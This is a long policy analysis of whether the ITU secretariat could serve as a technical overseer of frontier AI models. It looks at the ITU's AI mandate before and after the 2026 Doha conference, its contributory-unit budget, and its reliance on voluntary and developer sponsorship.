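# The ITU secretariat's capacity for technical oversight of frontier AI models

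## The ITU, its secretariat and the meaning of technical oversight

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications and digital technology. States founded it in 1865 to link their telegraph networks, and it is based in Geneva. Today it coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits, sets technical standards and helps countries extend their networks, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Plenipotentiary Conference opens in Doha to tackle key global technology challenges* (2026). It also administers a binding treaty, the Radio Regulations, under which states share the radio spectrum. That experience is one reason to consider the ITU as a host for binding international rules on artificial intelligence (AI), an idea raised in debates on AI governance.

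A host for such rules would have to convene meetings, keep track of the most capable models, measure what they can do and check what their developers declare. Whether the ITU's paid staff could take on that work depends partly on their legal authority and partly on money, people and equipment.

### Members and secretariat

The ITU has 194 member states. More than 1,000 companies, universities, research institutes and civil society organizations also belong to it, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026). A Sector Member is a company or other organization that pays to take part in the work of one of the ITU's sectors. Only member states vote at the Plenipotentiary Conference, the ITU's highest decision-making body, which meets every four years. The latest conference took place in Doha, Qatar, from 9 to 27 November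 2026. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reported that 158 of the 179 participating states signed the Final Acts, which collect the conference's decisions.

The conference has wide powers over the organization. Its delegates issue general directives on staffing, set basic salaries if necessary, examine and approve the accounts, and adopt amendments to the Constitution and Convention, the two treaties on which the ITU is based, according to slides on the website of the Caribbean Telecommunications Union (CTU, 2025). They also elect the Secretary-General, the Deputy Secretary-General and the directors of the three bureaux. In Doha they re-elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States as Secretary-General. The five officials' new terms start on 15 January 2027, according to InfoCom's *Η ITU θέτει προτεραιότητες για AI και ανθεκτικά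 δίκτυα* (2026).

Between conferences, a Council of 48 member states governs the ITU and adopts its two-year budgets. The ITU (2026) reported that the Council's April and May 2026 session approved the operational plan for 2027 and endorsed a draft strategic plan for the Doha conference.

The secretariat is the ITU's paid staff, and members' contributions cover most of its cost. It consists of the General Secretariat, which handles finance, personnel and conferences, and three bureaux:

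- The Radiocommunication Bureau processes satellite network filings, in which governments submit the planned frequencies and orbits of satellite systems.
- The Telecommunication Standardization Bureau supports the work on technical standards.
- The Telecommunication Development Bureau runs training and assistance projects, mostly in developing countries.

People commonly use "ITU" to mean both the members and the secretariat, which can mislead. ITU Recommendations are technical standards, voluntary unless a law or treaty makes them binding. Experts whom the members send and pay draft them in study groups, and the members approve them. Bureau staff organize the meetings and publish the results. A long list of ITU standards on AI is therefore poor evidence of what the secretariat's employees know about AI.

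The secretariat can take some initiative. In 2025 the Secretary-General began a review of all the ITU's AI work, and by the end of the year her staff had mapped more than 100 activities, according to the ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). She can report to the member states and make proposals, but they decide whether the secretariat takes on a major new function and gets the money for it.

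### One model release, three functions

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same general-purpose model can write software, analyse documents and answer scientific questions, whereas an older system might only have recognized faces. A model at the frontier this year drops out of the category as developers release stronger ones. An overseer would therefore need a rule for which models count, perhaps based on the amount of computation used in training or the score on an agreed set of tasks, and people competent to revise that rule.

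Suppose that a company trains a new model, Meridian, in a data centre abroad and plans to sell access to it worldwide.

A registry records which models exist, who is responsible for them and what their developers have declared about them. Before the release, the company would file a form giving Meridian's name and version, the legal entity responsible for it, where it was trained, the computing power used (say, 20,000 chips running for 60 days) and the results of the company's own safety tests. Registry staff would ask for any missing information, issue an entry and require an update whenever the company changed the model. An official in any country could then find out whom to contact about Meridian, but the entry would still consist of the company's own claims.

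Testing, also called model evaluation, means running a model on chosen tasks to measure its capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. Testers might have Meridian attack software with known security flaws and count how many it can exploit. They might then try to get around the safeguards that stop it from helping with a weapon. They would probably also ask for a version with those safeguards switched off, because a model may refuse to do something it is able to do. Their findings would hold for the version they received, under the conditions they chose. If the company later sold a modified Meridian, or trained a stronger model and never declared it, the testers could not detect either from their results.

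Inspection means checking a developer's or data centre's declarations against records, equipment or people, on site or remotely. Inspectors would count the chips in the data centre and compare its logs with the company's form. The declared training run comes to 28.8 million chip-hours (20,000 chips × 60 days × 24 hours). If the logs record 50 million in those 60 days, the company would have to explain the other 21.2 million. There may be an innocent explanation, such as failed runs or serving older models to customers, or the company may have trained an unregistered model. Inspectors could also compare a digital fingerprint of the model on sale with that of the version the testers received, but none of these checks would measure how dangerous Meridian is.

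The three functions support one another. Testers need a registry to know which models to request, and without inspection nobody knows whether its entries are true. An organization could still be competent at one function and very poor at another.

### Capacity and legal authority

Capacity is the ability to perform a function. It has five parts, which are money, staff, expertise, secure facilities and access to models. Staff and expertise are separate because an office can employ hundreds of people and have nobody who could design a test for Meridian. Secure facilities are the buildings and computer systems in which staff can handle material that others would like to steal, such as the model, unpublished test results or the layout of a data centre. Access is separate from money because an office that can pay for salaries and buildings may still be unable to make a developer hand over a model.

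Legal authority is the right to require the company to file the form, submit Meridian for testing or let inspectors into the data centre. For the ITU, this authority would have to come from states, through an amendment to the Constitution or Convention or through a separate treaty. An institution can have either authority or capacity without the other. If states gave ITU inspectors a right to enter every large data centre in the world, the ITU might still have nobody to send. A university laboratory might have staff who could test Meridian very well but no right to demand access to it.

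Access to models is hard to classify as capacity or authority because a developer may grant it by agreement or under legal compulsion. The clearest division treats a connection to the right version, on terms that let testers do their job, as capacity, and the right to insist on such access as authority.

### The AI mandate before and after Doha

The ITU's member states have so far given it a modest brief on AI. They adopted their first AI-specific resolution in Bucharest in 2022, according to Global Partners Digital's *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary*. In that resolution, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (Resolution 214, 2022), they resolved that the ITU should, "within its mandate and core competencies", continue its work on AI related to telecommunications and foster the networks and services on which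 others can deploy AI.

The resolution contains six instructions to the Secretary-General:

1. Coordinate the ITU's activities under the resolution.
2. Focus on networks that support AI and on AI that makes networks more efficient.
3. Work with other UN agencies, for example through AI for Good, the ITU's programme of AI events and projects, and through an "AI Repository".
4. Foster the sharing of information and advice, particularly for developing countries.
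5. Look for opportunities to cooperate with other organizations.
6. Report each year to the Council, and to the next Plenipotentiary Conference.

The bureau directors are to support their sectors' work on AI in telecommunications, but no one is assigned to register, test or inspect models. The AI Repository is meant to identify practical applications of AI that serve the UN's development goals, and it does not track models or their developers.

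Members have since added AI resolutions for particular sectors. They agreed on priorities for AI standards at the 2024 standardization assembly in New Delhi, according to the ITU's *New global agreements on AI, metaverse and sustainability* (2024). The development sector's resolution, which Egypt proposed, calls for technical assistance and capacity building, as MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* reports.

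Some of the work under these resolutions superficially resembles oversight. In the Secretary-General's March 2026 report, the ITU described the UN AI Resource Hub, a searchable directory it built with UNESCO and the UN Development Programme. The directory lists more than 800 of the UN system's own AI projects, so a company's new model would not appear there. The ITU also offers a "sandbox", a shared set of computing power, data and models that researchers and officials can use to develop and validate their own AI solutions.

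The closest thing to model evaluation is a benchmarking framework for generative AI in telecommunications, which Study Group 13, not the staff, is developing. The framework covers the use of these models in telecom networks, which is very different from testing whether a frontier model can hack into a bank. The report describes nothing that resembles inspection.

The secretariat does have one role in the wider debate. With UNESCO and the UN technology envoy's office, it serves as joint secretariat for two bodies that the UN General Assembly set up, the International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The work consists of selection procedures, consultations and meetings.

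Before the Doha conference, there was pressure both to widen this mandate and to keep it as it is. In July 2026, communications administrations from the Regional Commonwealth in the field of Communications (RCC, 2026) considered proposals for the conference on the "opportunities and risks" of AI. The Council of the European Union supported work on standards "in line with the ITU mandate". The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, argued in its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) against any expansion into areas already managed by organizations that include companies, engineers and civil society. It was mainly concerned about the internet's architecture, but the same objection would apply to a new ITU role in AI.

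Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) reports that governments agreed to expand the ITU's work on AI. According to the ITU's own summary, which the trade site IT-Online carried, member states agreed to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support international AI standards and best practices for more efficient and resilient networks, and help developing countries build AI skills.

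Resolution 214 already covered efficient networks and help for developing countries, but the tasks that delegates set in 2022 did not include security, interoperability or international AI standards. Adding these partly catches up with existing practice, since study groups were already writing AI standards. The change could still matter for oversight, because a Recommendation can specify how to test a model. However, the summary does not assign the secretariat to run such tests, and it does not mention registering or inspecting models.

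The answer is less certain for Doha than for Bucharest. The ITU posted the provisional Final Acts on 27 November, but CircleID reported that only authorized ITU users can open them, so the public cannot compare the two conferences' decisions on AI line by line. The ITU's press office would hardly have left out a power to test or inspect frontier models, which would have been the largest step in the history of the ITU's AI work. But its short summary could easily have left out a request for a feasibility study or for a voluntary list of models.

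Syria's state news agency, SANA, reported broader decisions to strengthen international cooperation in "AI governance" in *بمشاركة سوريا.. الاتحاد الدولي للاتصالات يقر خططه الاستراتيجية والمالية حتى 2030* (2026). The phrase deserves little weight because SANA quoted no text from the decisions and put attendance at 194 states, while the ITU counted 179.

The conference also approved strategic and financial plans for 2028–2031, according to InfoCom. The next regular Plenipotentiary Conference is due in 2030. If states wanted the secretariat to oversee models before then, they would probably have to fit the work into these plans or fund it separately.

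### The argument from capacity

Suppose that states did want the ITU to oversee frontier models and were ready to grant it the authority. A sceptic could still object:

1. Technical oversight of frontier models requires money, staff, expertise, access to models and secure facilities on a certain scale.
2. The ITU secretariat lacks these resources.
3. The ITU and its members cannot readily make good the lack.

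If all three premises are true, the secretariat is not a credible host, whatever powers a treaty might give it.

The resources needed for oversight depend on the function. A registry of a few dozen models might need a small office and a well-protected database. Testing requires specialists whom developers also want to hire, and developers who are willing or obliged to share their models. The secretariat quite possibly has, or nearly has, what a registry needs but almost nothing of what testing needs. In that case, the objection would defeat the proposal for testing but not the one for a registry.

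Whose resources count is also debatable. The secretariat can call on experts from its members, and the ITU looks much better equipped if they are counted along with its own staff. But companies that build AI models can also pay to join a sector and send experts, so some of this expertise may come from the firms under oversight or from their competitors.

The sceptic's case depends mostly on the claim that the secretariat's shortage of people who can test models is hard to fix. Every body that tests models today once had no one to do it, so a present shortage is weak evidence of what the ITU could do later. The sceptic has to point to obstacles that the ITU would face and a new specialist institute would not. Plausible ones are budgets that need broad agreement among governments, pay scales that the secretariat cannot set for itself, and developers' reluctance to show their models to an organization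 that answers to 194 states, some of them rivals.

A defender of the ITU can reply that the secretariat could keep the register and leave the testing to outside laboratories. It would then need enough expertise to judge the laboratories' work, which is more than clerical skill but much less than it would need to do the testing itself.

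## Member contributions and the regular budget

Member states supply about two-thirds of the ITU's two-year regular budget. Companies and universities also pay membership fees, and the secretariat earns more through cost recovery, meaning fees and sales that pay for a particular service. The yearly payments that members owe, whether they are states or companies, are called assessed contributions. Each government chooses how much it will contribute, despite the name, and is not assessed on what it can afford.

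### The contributory unit

Each member state chooses a class of contribution, which is the number of contributory units, or the fraction of one, that it pays each year. The unit is the same amount for all states, and the Council set it at CHF 318,000 a year in the ITU's *Biennial budget of the Union for 2026-2027* (2025). The United States has chosen 35 units, more than any other state, so it owes CHF 11.13 million a year. Ethiopia and about 40 other states each pay one-sixteenth of a unit, or CHF 19,875 a year. Together they pay less than Belgium, which has chosen three units.

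No formula links a state's contribution class to its wealth. According to the ITU's *Contributory units* (2026), France pays for 21 units and China for 20, while Kuwait pays for five and Indonesia for one. The secretariat does expect states to move up from the lowest classes once they no longer count as least developed countries, and it has written to Bhutan and to São Tomé and Príncipe to say so. Some small states that are not least developed countries also pay in the lowest classes under exceptions the Council granted, the earliest in 1967.

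Member states set the value of the contributory unit for four years at a time. For 2028–2031, the Council set a provisional value in 2025, and the Secretary-General then asked every member to name a provisional class of contribution by the end of that year. Her staff used the answers to estimate revenue and drafted a financial plan. The Plenipotentiary Conference sets the final value and the spending limits in Decision 5, and the Council then adopts two two-year budgets within those limits.

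Companies that join as Sector Members pay CHF 63,600 a year per unit, a fifth of the unit price for states. Associates, which are organizations with narrower participation rights, pay CHF 10,600 a year in the radiocommunication and standardization sectors, and a university in a developed country pays CHF 3,975. The adopted budget includes an expected CHF 28.2 million from all Sector Members over 2026 and 2027, or CHF 14.1 million a year, only about a quarter more than the United States alone owes.

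### Dependence on large payers

The five largest payers are the United States (35 units), Japan (30), Germany (25), France (21) and China (20). Together they contribute 131 of about 356 units (37%), worth CHF 41.7 million a year. The United States and China, where most developers of frontier models have their headquarters, contribute 55 units, or CHF 17.5 million a year, which is 15% of all member states' contributions. The secretariat would risk offending both governments if it published awkward findings about American and Chinese models.

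Those governments could not cut their contributions at will, because Article 28 of the ITU Constitution limits how far a member can lower its class from one period to the next. A member that pays for three units or more appears to be limited to a 15% reduction, with the result rounded down to a whole unit. On that reading, the United States could drop from 35 units to 29 (85% of 35 is 29.75). The ITU would lose CHF 1.91 million a year, or CHF 7.63 million over a four-year plan. The annual loss would be painful but small, at about 1.2% of the adopted budget for 2026. Even if the rule allowed a cut twice as deep, the loss would be CHF 3.8 million a year.

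A member that stopped paying would do far more damage. If the United States missed its payment, the ITU would be short CHF 11.13 million, or 7% of the 2026 budget. The penalty for paying late is mild. According to the ITU, overdue contributions bear interest at 3% a year from the start of April and 6% a year from the start of July, so the United States would owe about CHF 417,000 in interest by the end of the first year. The secretariat had calculated CHF 2.32 million in interest on overdue contributions as of 31 December 2025, which suggests that late payment is a familiar problem.

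The largest payers' intentions for 2028–2031 are unclear. Only 42 states answered the Secretary-General's request for provisional classes, and of these only Venezuela changed its class, from half a unit to a quarter. Germany and France kept theirs. The ITU's column for changes is blank for the United States, Japan and China, so they had probably not replied. The secretariat based its revenue estimate on their existing classes.

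Members that contribute more do not get more votes. The five largest contributors all won seats on the Council for 2027–2030, according to Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026), but they hold only five of the 48 seats. Russia, which pays for 15 units, is not on the new Council, while Jamaica and Rwanda, which each pay for a quarter of a unit (CHF 79,500 a year), are. A coalition of small contributors could therefore vote for a larger budget that others would mostly have to fund. In practice, a large contributor has leverage because it could lower its contribution class or pay late, and the other members know this when they discuss money.

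### The 2026–2027 budget

The Council adopted a budget of CHF 160.12 million for 2026 and CHF 167.11 million for 2027, a total of CHF 327.23 million. The second year costs more mainly because of the World Radiocommunication Conference, where states revise the Radio Regulations.

The ITU's *Draft biennial budget of the Union for 2026-2027* (2025), which the secretariat proposed in April 2025, gives a slightly higher figure of CHF 333.24 million for the same two years. To balance that draft, the secretariat had counted on a large rise in satellite filing fees. According to the ITU's *Update on budget 2026-2027* (2025), councillors accepted that some rise was necessary but thought that the secretariat had not justified its costs, and they approved a smaller one. They left each sector's planned spending unchanged, added a "global reduction" of CHF 6.008 million and told the secretariat to work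 out where to make the cuts.

By December 2025 the secretariat had found savings of CHF 2.1 million from short-term consultancies, CHF 1.6 million from automation and remote working, CHF 1.4 million from general cost containment and CHF 0.94 million from travel over the two years. The cut to consultancies matters most for oversight, because the ITU uses short contracts to buy specialized expertise that its permanent staff lack. An office that suddenly needed three people who could evaluate AI models would probably turn to such contracts first. The ITU's *Annual review of revenue and expenses of the implementation of the budget* (2026) also reports closer scrutiny of spending plans and more frequent checks on spending.

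The adopted budget counts on the following revenue:

| Source | CHF million, two years | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Member states | 226.4 | 68% |
| Sector Members | 28.2 | 8% |
| Associates and academic members | 5.2 | 2% |
| Sales of publications | 31.4 | 9% |
| Satellite filing fees | 29.0 | 9% |
| Interest, project fees and other revenue | 12.2 | 4% |
| **Total planned revenue** | **332.4** | **100%** |

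The secretariat sets aside CHF 5 million of this total for its information technology fund and CHF 1.5 million for its building fund. It adds CHF 1.36 million that India contributes to the ITU's office in New Delhi, which leaves the CHF 327.23 million to spend.

Salaries, pensions, health insurance and other staff costs come to CHF 271.8 million over the two years, or just under 82% of planned spending before the global reduction. That leaves about CHF 61 million, less its share of the reduction, for everything else, including travel, contractors, rent, electricity and audits. Capital spending, which covers equipment worth more than CHF 5,000 that lasts for over a year, is CHF 842,000 for the whole organization over the two years. An office that tested models could rent computing power instead of buying it, but the rent would also have to come out of the limited non-staff money.

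Before the reduction, the General Secretariat had CHF 184.0 million for the two years, more than half of the total. The standardization sector, which does most of the work on AI standards, had CHF 28.0 million, and the department that runs the ITU's own computer systems had CHF 39.3 million. A new oversight unit of any size would stand out in this budget, and other departments would quickly see whose funding had been used for it.

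The ITU's reserves would also pay for little oversight of frontier models. The Council allows the Secretary-General to draw on the Reserve Account to meet rises in UN salary scales and changes in the exchange rate, as long as she keeps the account at the level that Decision 5 prescribes. An earlier version of that decision set the target above 6% of annual expenses, which would be roughly CHF 10 million at the 2027 level. The reserve is meant to cover unexpected costs, but a permanent inspectorate or testing laboratory would need money every year.

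### A price unchanged since 2006

The contributory unit has been CHF 318,000 for two decades. Consumer prices in Geneva rose by 10.5% between January 2006 and January 2026, according to the ITU's *Draft financial plan for 2028-2031* (2026), so the unit would now be CHF 351,400 if it had kept pace. It has lost nearly a tenth of its purchasing power. That is a modest loss over 20 years, but the secretariat cannot set its own pay scales. In the April 2025 draft, it attributed most of a two-year cost increase of CHF 7.35 million to higher staff costs.

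In January 2025 the secretariat asked for more. It estimated in the ITU's *Proposal for an increase in the contributory unit* (2025) that spending would reach CHF 737.3 million over the four years 2028–2031 against revenue of CHF 642.8 million. The gap of CHF 94.5 million works out at CHF 23.6 million a year, of which the secretariat hoped to close CHF 3.5 million through efficiencies. The rise needed to close the rest depended on how much of the cost of satellite filings the Council would let it recover:

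| Extra satellite fees a year | Rise in the unit | Proposed unit |
|---|---:|---:|
| CHF 11.8 million | 6.41% | CHF 338,387 |
| CHF 5.9 million | 10.95% | CHF 352,832 |
| None | 15.5% | CHF 367,276 |

Almost none of this money was for new work. Besides inflation, the secretariat cited extra costs averaging CHF 11.5 million a year. The largest were computer systems (CHF 4.75 million a year) and the new headquarters building (CHF 3 million). Others included building maintenance and health insurance for retired staff. Another CHF 1.5 million a year would have paid for tasks assigned by world conferences. The secretariat explicitly left out additional resources for its programmes, although it asked members to consider them. The highest option would have strengthened the ITU's reserves by 2028 but would not have given it a budget line for overseeing AI.

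By the Council's June 2025 session, the secretariat was proposing to keep the contributory unit at CHF 318,000 rather than raise it, and the Council provisionally agreed, according to the ITU's *Methodology for review and revision of the contributory unit* (2026). Councillors also asked for ideas on a method for adjusting the unit in future, which might take account of inflation, performance and the cost of new mandates. Any change under such a method would take effect only from 2032. The Secretary-General later indicated that no one would propose an increase in Doha.

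### The financial plan for 2028–2031

With the price frozen, the secretariat drew up a smaller plan. Its draft of March 2026 provides for CHF 646.96 million over four years, about CHF 90 million less than the spending it had projected 14 months earlier. The sum is also slightly below what the ITU would spend if it repeated the 2026–2027 budget twice. The totals look like this:

| Period | Status | CHF million |
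|---|---|---:|
| 2022–2023 (two years) | Spent | 315.57 |
| 2024–2025 (two years) | Adopted | 329.07 |
| 2026–2027 (two years) | Proposed, April 2025 | 333.24 |
| 2026–2027 (two years) | Adopted | 327.23 |
| 2028–2031 (four years) | Proposed, March 2026 | 646.96 |

Staff account for four-fifths of spending, so a flat budget and rising pay lead fairly directly to fewer people. The ITU forecast "a moderate reduction in overall staffing levels" for the period but did not say how many posts would go. It planned to leave some vacancies unfilled, agree on departures with individual employees, rely on retirements and resignations, and move the remaining staff to where they were most useful. These methods are kinder than dismissals, but they give managers limited control over which skills they lose. They also make it harder to hire specialists in an unfamiliar field, because each new post competes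 with one that a department has just given up.

The draft lists what the plan could not pay for. Some items are administrative, such as keeping the organization running while builders replace part of its headquarters. The list also includes stable funding for AI initiatives, which the ITU mostly supports through voluntary contributions, and money to carry out the decisions of future world conferences. Three conferences in the previous four years had adopted resolutions that they estimated would need more than CHF 15 million in additional funding, none of which was in the financial plans.

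News reports on the financial plan that the Doha conference approved, including InfoCom's, do not give the total, the unit or the classes that members finally chose. The unit very probably remains CHF 318,000, because the Council had provisionally agreed on that figure and the Secretary-General had ruled out proposing another. The total is harder to estimate. If the United States had dropped six units in Doha, for example, the ITU would have had to cut the plan by CHF 7.6 million or find the money elsewhere.

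### Whether a tight budget means incapacity

The ITU secretariat appears to have no spare money for overseeing frontier models today. However, the governments that would assign it this task also set its budget, so they could fund the work in future.

The sums they declined to pay were small by the standards of national budgets. Under the highest of the three options, the United States would have paid an extra CHF 1.72 million a year and a state in the lowest class about CHF 3,080. Poverty can hardly explain why the larger payers held back. Other agencies have also persuaded governments to pay more. In its January 2025 proposal the secretariat pointed to the Universal Postal Union, whose budget grew by 5.1% between 2016 and 2021. (Another of its examples, an 8% rise in planned spending at the World Intellectual Property Organization, is less telling because that agency lives mainly on fees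 for patents and trademarks.)

Members' funding choices show what they value. In 2022 they allowed up to CHF 85 million for interpretation, translation and text processing in 2024–2027, well over what the standardization sector receives in the same period. In the draft plan for 2028–2031, the secretariat assigned CHF 99.9 million, or 31% of the first two years' funds, to the use of the radio spectrum. Both choices make sense for an organization that works in six languages and administers a treaty on spectrum. Governments could give the oversight of AI models a similar priority in the budget if they came to regard it as equally essential.

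Still, the freeze is weak evidence of how governments would respond to a request to pay for oversight. They were asked to pay for computer systems, a building and retirees' insurance, and governments that balk at an agency's overheads may be more generous towards a function they see as a matter of security. They also never clearly refused, since the secretariat had dropped its proposal by the time the Council made its decision in June 2025, probably because it sensed that the proposal would fail.

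The unfunded resolutions are more worrying for a supporter of the ITU. Member governments often agree on a task and leave the secretariat to find the money. They have tried to fix this. A report by their working group on finance describes a model for estimating what a proposal would cost, which the secretariat tried out on European proposals for a development conference. Delegates objected that proposals change too much during negotiations for early estimates to be accurate, and that the extra bureaucracy could slow decisions down. Councillors were still divided in 2026, according to the ITU's record of the discussion, and one argued that such estimates might not be a reliable basis for decisions. An oversight mandate could easily pass in the same way, with a resolution that instructs the Secretary-General to register or test AI models "within existing resources".

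The contributory unit also makes it awkward to fund something that only some members want. Every state pays the same price per unit, so raising it to fund oversight would charge supporters and opponents alike. The United States would bear almost a tenth of any increase in member states' contributions, whether or not it wanted an international body to examine American models. Willing governments could choose higher contribution classes, but the extra money would go into the general budget, and the whole Council decides how to spend it. Governments that want to fund only one activity usually make voluntary contributions instead.

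## How the ITU pays for its AI work

The ITU pays for most of its work on AI with voluntary contributions, which donors give outside the regular budget, usually for a particular project or event. The Council has twice added money left over from the regular budget. Some of the donors develop AI models, which would create a conflict of interest if the secretariat had to examine those models.

### What the money pays for

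The ITU's best-known AI activity is AI for Good, a programme it has run since 2017, which holds a summit in Geneva every summer. More than 12,000 people from 177 countries came to Geneva for the July 2026 summit and a UN forum held the same week, according to eTrade for all's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026). The 2025 summit had 280 sessions and more than 800 speakers, the secretariat told member states in the ITU's *AI for Good* (2026). Between summits, the programme runs a networking site with 55,000 members, a pitching competition for start-ups, a robotics challenge for schoolchildren and an AI film festival. This is mostly events work, which requires skill in logistics, publicity and fundraising.

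The secretariat also runs training. In October 2025 it launched a course on AI governance in which officials from more than 30 countries drafted five-year plans. It also used money from Japan to hold workshops in Asia for 253 people. Teaching these courses requires a fairly good knowledge of AI policy, but not the ability to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

The staff mainly coordinate standards work. They maintain a database of more than 800 AI standards and technical publications from several organizations, and hold an annual summit with ISO and IEC, two other international standards bodies. Study Group 21, one of the members' study groups, is working on methods for evaluating AI models, including testing frameworks and benchmarks for trustworthiness, according to the ITU's December 2025 report on its AI work. A standard based on this work could describe how to test a model, but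 the ITU would still need a laboratory to run the tests.

The ITU's work with other UN agencies is diplomatic and administrative. The ITU and UNESCO co-chair a working group of more than 60 UN entities on AI. They also helped organize the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva just before the 2026 summit, as IISD reported.

Some of these activities involve running models. The ITU has held more than 100 machine-learning competitions, in which entrants build models for tasks such as managing a communications network. Scoring the entries is a simple form of testing. The ITU also coordinates GENIE.AI, an open generative AI system that outside contributors support and that governments can adapt for public services. In both cases people want to find out whether a model is useful, and its builders welcome the testing. Testers of a frontier model would look for harmful abilities that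 the developer may have missed or may prefer not to publicize. The ITU's March 2026 report on its AI activities does not describe any staff who do this.

### Money from savings

In June 2025 the Council gave CHF 500,000 to AI activities. The money came from CHF 5.65 million that the secretariat had saved on the 2024 budget, according to the ITU's *Allocations of savings achieved in 2024 budget implementation* (2025). The secretariat used the CHF 500,000 to set up an AI Fund.

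A year later the Council added CHF 1.0 million for AI for Good from the CHF 11.44 million saved in 2025, according to the ITU's *Allocations of savings achieved in 2025 budget implementation* (2026). The money is to pay for 18 consultants and short-term project staff over 2026 and 2027. That averages about CHF 55,600 each, or CHF 27,800 a year, which is far below a full-time professional salary in Geneva, so most of the 18 must be working part-time or for a few months.

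The ITU's explanation of the request lists their duties:

- Communications, signing up sponsors, recruiting members and partners, running the networking site and administrative support.
- Work with other standards organizations, including upkeep of the standards database.
- Technical guidance on AI standards, particularly for developing countries, through competitions and training.

The third item is the most technical, but even it does not include testing frontier models. Under the first item, the ITU is spending part of its savings on finding sponsors.

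In March 2026 the secretariat had described the same CHF 1 million much more vaguely, as support for "AI initiatives", including partnerships and "technical dialogue". One councillor asked how much the ITU was already spending on AI, since outside donors were supposed to fund such work, and several would not decide until the secretariat changed the document, according to the ITU's *Report by the Chair of the Standing Committee on Administration and Management* (2026). The secretariat then produced the version that named the consultants and their duties.

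The deputy to the director of the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau defended the request partly by saying that some 20 new members had joined the ITU through AI for Good. If all of them were Associates in the standardization sector, they would pay a total of CHF 212,000 a year in fees, and Sector Members would pay considerably more. These fees therefore offset some of the programme's cost to the regular budget.

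Savings are still a poor basis for permanent work. In 2025 the secretariat planned to spend CHF 164.3 million. It recorded CHF 156.08 million in expenses and appropriations against revenue of CHF 167.52 million, and it warned the Council that most of these gains would not recur. One councillor thought the savings came mainly from delayed recruitment and postponed activities. If so, AI for Good got its consultants partly because other offices had vacancies. A team that tested models could not rely on such savings, because it would have to request salary funding again every year or two and would get nothing in a year without a surplus.

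The ITU's draft financial plan for 2028–2031 left out stable funding for AI. After almost a decade of summits, the ITU's most prominent AI programme still relied on donors and whatever money the Council could spare.

When the Council approved the CHF 1.0 million, it also told the Secretary-General to report to the Doha conference on AI for Good's financial outlook. The report was to cover all contributions, including those in kind, and recommend how to sustain the programme. News accounts of the conference do not say what she recommended or whether delegates acted on it, and IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) lists the agreed AI priorities but mentions no money for them. The contributory unit was very probably frozen, so any stable allocation for AI would have had to take money from something else.

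### Voluntary contributions in 2025

The ITU received CHF 24.5 million in voluntary cash contributions in 2025, including CHF 5.2 million in sponsorship, mostly for events. Its *Report on voluntary contributions and sponsorships received in 2025* (2026) lists them by donor and purpose. The largest entries have little to do with AI. UNICEF, for example, gave CHF 5.7 million for Giga, a joint project to connect schools to the internet.

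The entries whose stated purpose mentions AI add up to about CHF 4.33 million, or 18% of the total. Of this, CHF 2.86 million was sponsorship for the AI for Good summit and events attached to it. This includes CHF 30,000 that one sponsor paid in advance for 2026. The largest summit sponsors were the Swiss foreign ministry, with CHF 260,000, and the law firm DLA Piper, with CHF 250,000.

The total for AI is higher. The European Commission gave CHF 1.25 million for a project called "Capacity development for digital transformation", which includes the course on AI governance but does not mention AI in its name. Gifts in kind, such as free computing power or staff time, are not on the list.

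Google gave the most for AI. It contributed CHF 786,136 to a project on AI and robotics skills, under which the ITU plans to train teachers and set up school clubs in five African countries. All the governments on the list together gave slightly less for AI, about CHF 776,000. Eight contributors that develop AI models, or whose parent companies do, gave the following amounts in 2025:

| Contributor | For AI (CHF) | For all purposes (CHF) |
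|---|---:|---:|
| Google | 786,136 | 786,136 |
| Technology Innovation Institute (Abu Dhabi) | 187,500 | 187,500 |
| Microsoft | 180,000 | 287,000 |
| Amazon | 75,000 | 180,000 |
| Alibaba | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Huawei | 45,000 | 326,610 |
| IBM | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| TikTok | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| **Total** | **1,398,636** | **1,892,246** |

These eight supplied about a third of the identifiable money for AI. The share rises to 45% if China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom also count as developers. They are telecom operators that train language models, and together they gave CHF 544,500 for the summit. Google is certainly a leading frontier developer, but few of the other contributors are. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek do not appear among the donors.

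### Independence from developers

An examiner is financially independent of a company if the company cannot influence the examiner's work by giving or withholding money. This depends on how much of the examiner's income comes from the company and how easily the company can stop paying.

The eight contributors gave CHF 1.89 million in 2025, about 1% of the ITU's combined regular revenue and voluntary contributions. The ITU could have continued nearly all its work without that money.

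AI for Good is far more exposed. The same contributors supplied 21% of the summit's sponsorship, or 40% if the three Chinese operators are included. A sponsor can also decline to sponsor the next summit, whereas a large member state can reduce its contribution class only gradually.

Suppose the developer of Meridian, the invented model from the first section, is a gold sponsor of the summit. South Korea's science ministry paid CHF 112,500 for that status in 2025. In May, the secretariat's testers find that Meridian's safeguards are easy to get around, and they want to publish before the summit in July. The company asks for two more months to fix the problem. The request may be reasonable, but the colleagues who negotiated the sponsorship would have a reason to support it even if it weren't. If the testers agreed to wait, a competitor could plausibly claim that the company had paid for the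 delay.

A sponsor of this size could hardly buy a favourable verdict from the ITU as an organization. But an office that both sought sponsorship from developers and tested their models would be compromised, because outsiders could not tell which of its decisions the money had affected. A rival company or government could easily dismiss even its honest findings.

Companies can also gain influence without giving money. ITEdgeNews' *AI beckons to everyone everywhere* reports that the AI for Good Global Commission held its first meeting in July 2026, with Rwandan President Paul Kagame and Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff as co-chairs. Salesforce sells AI software but was not among the ITU's donors in 2025. A rule only about money would not cover this kind of role.

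### Keeping sponsorship and oversight apart

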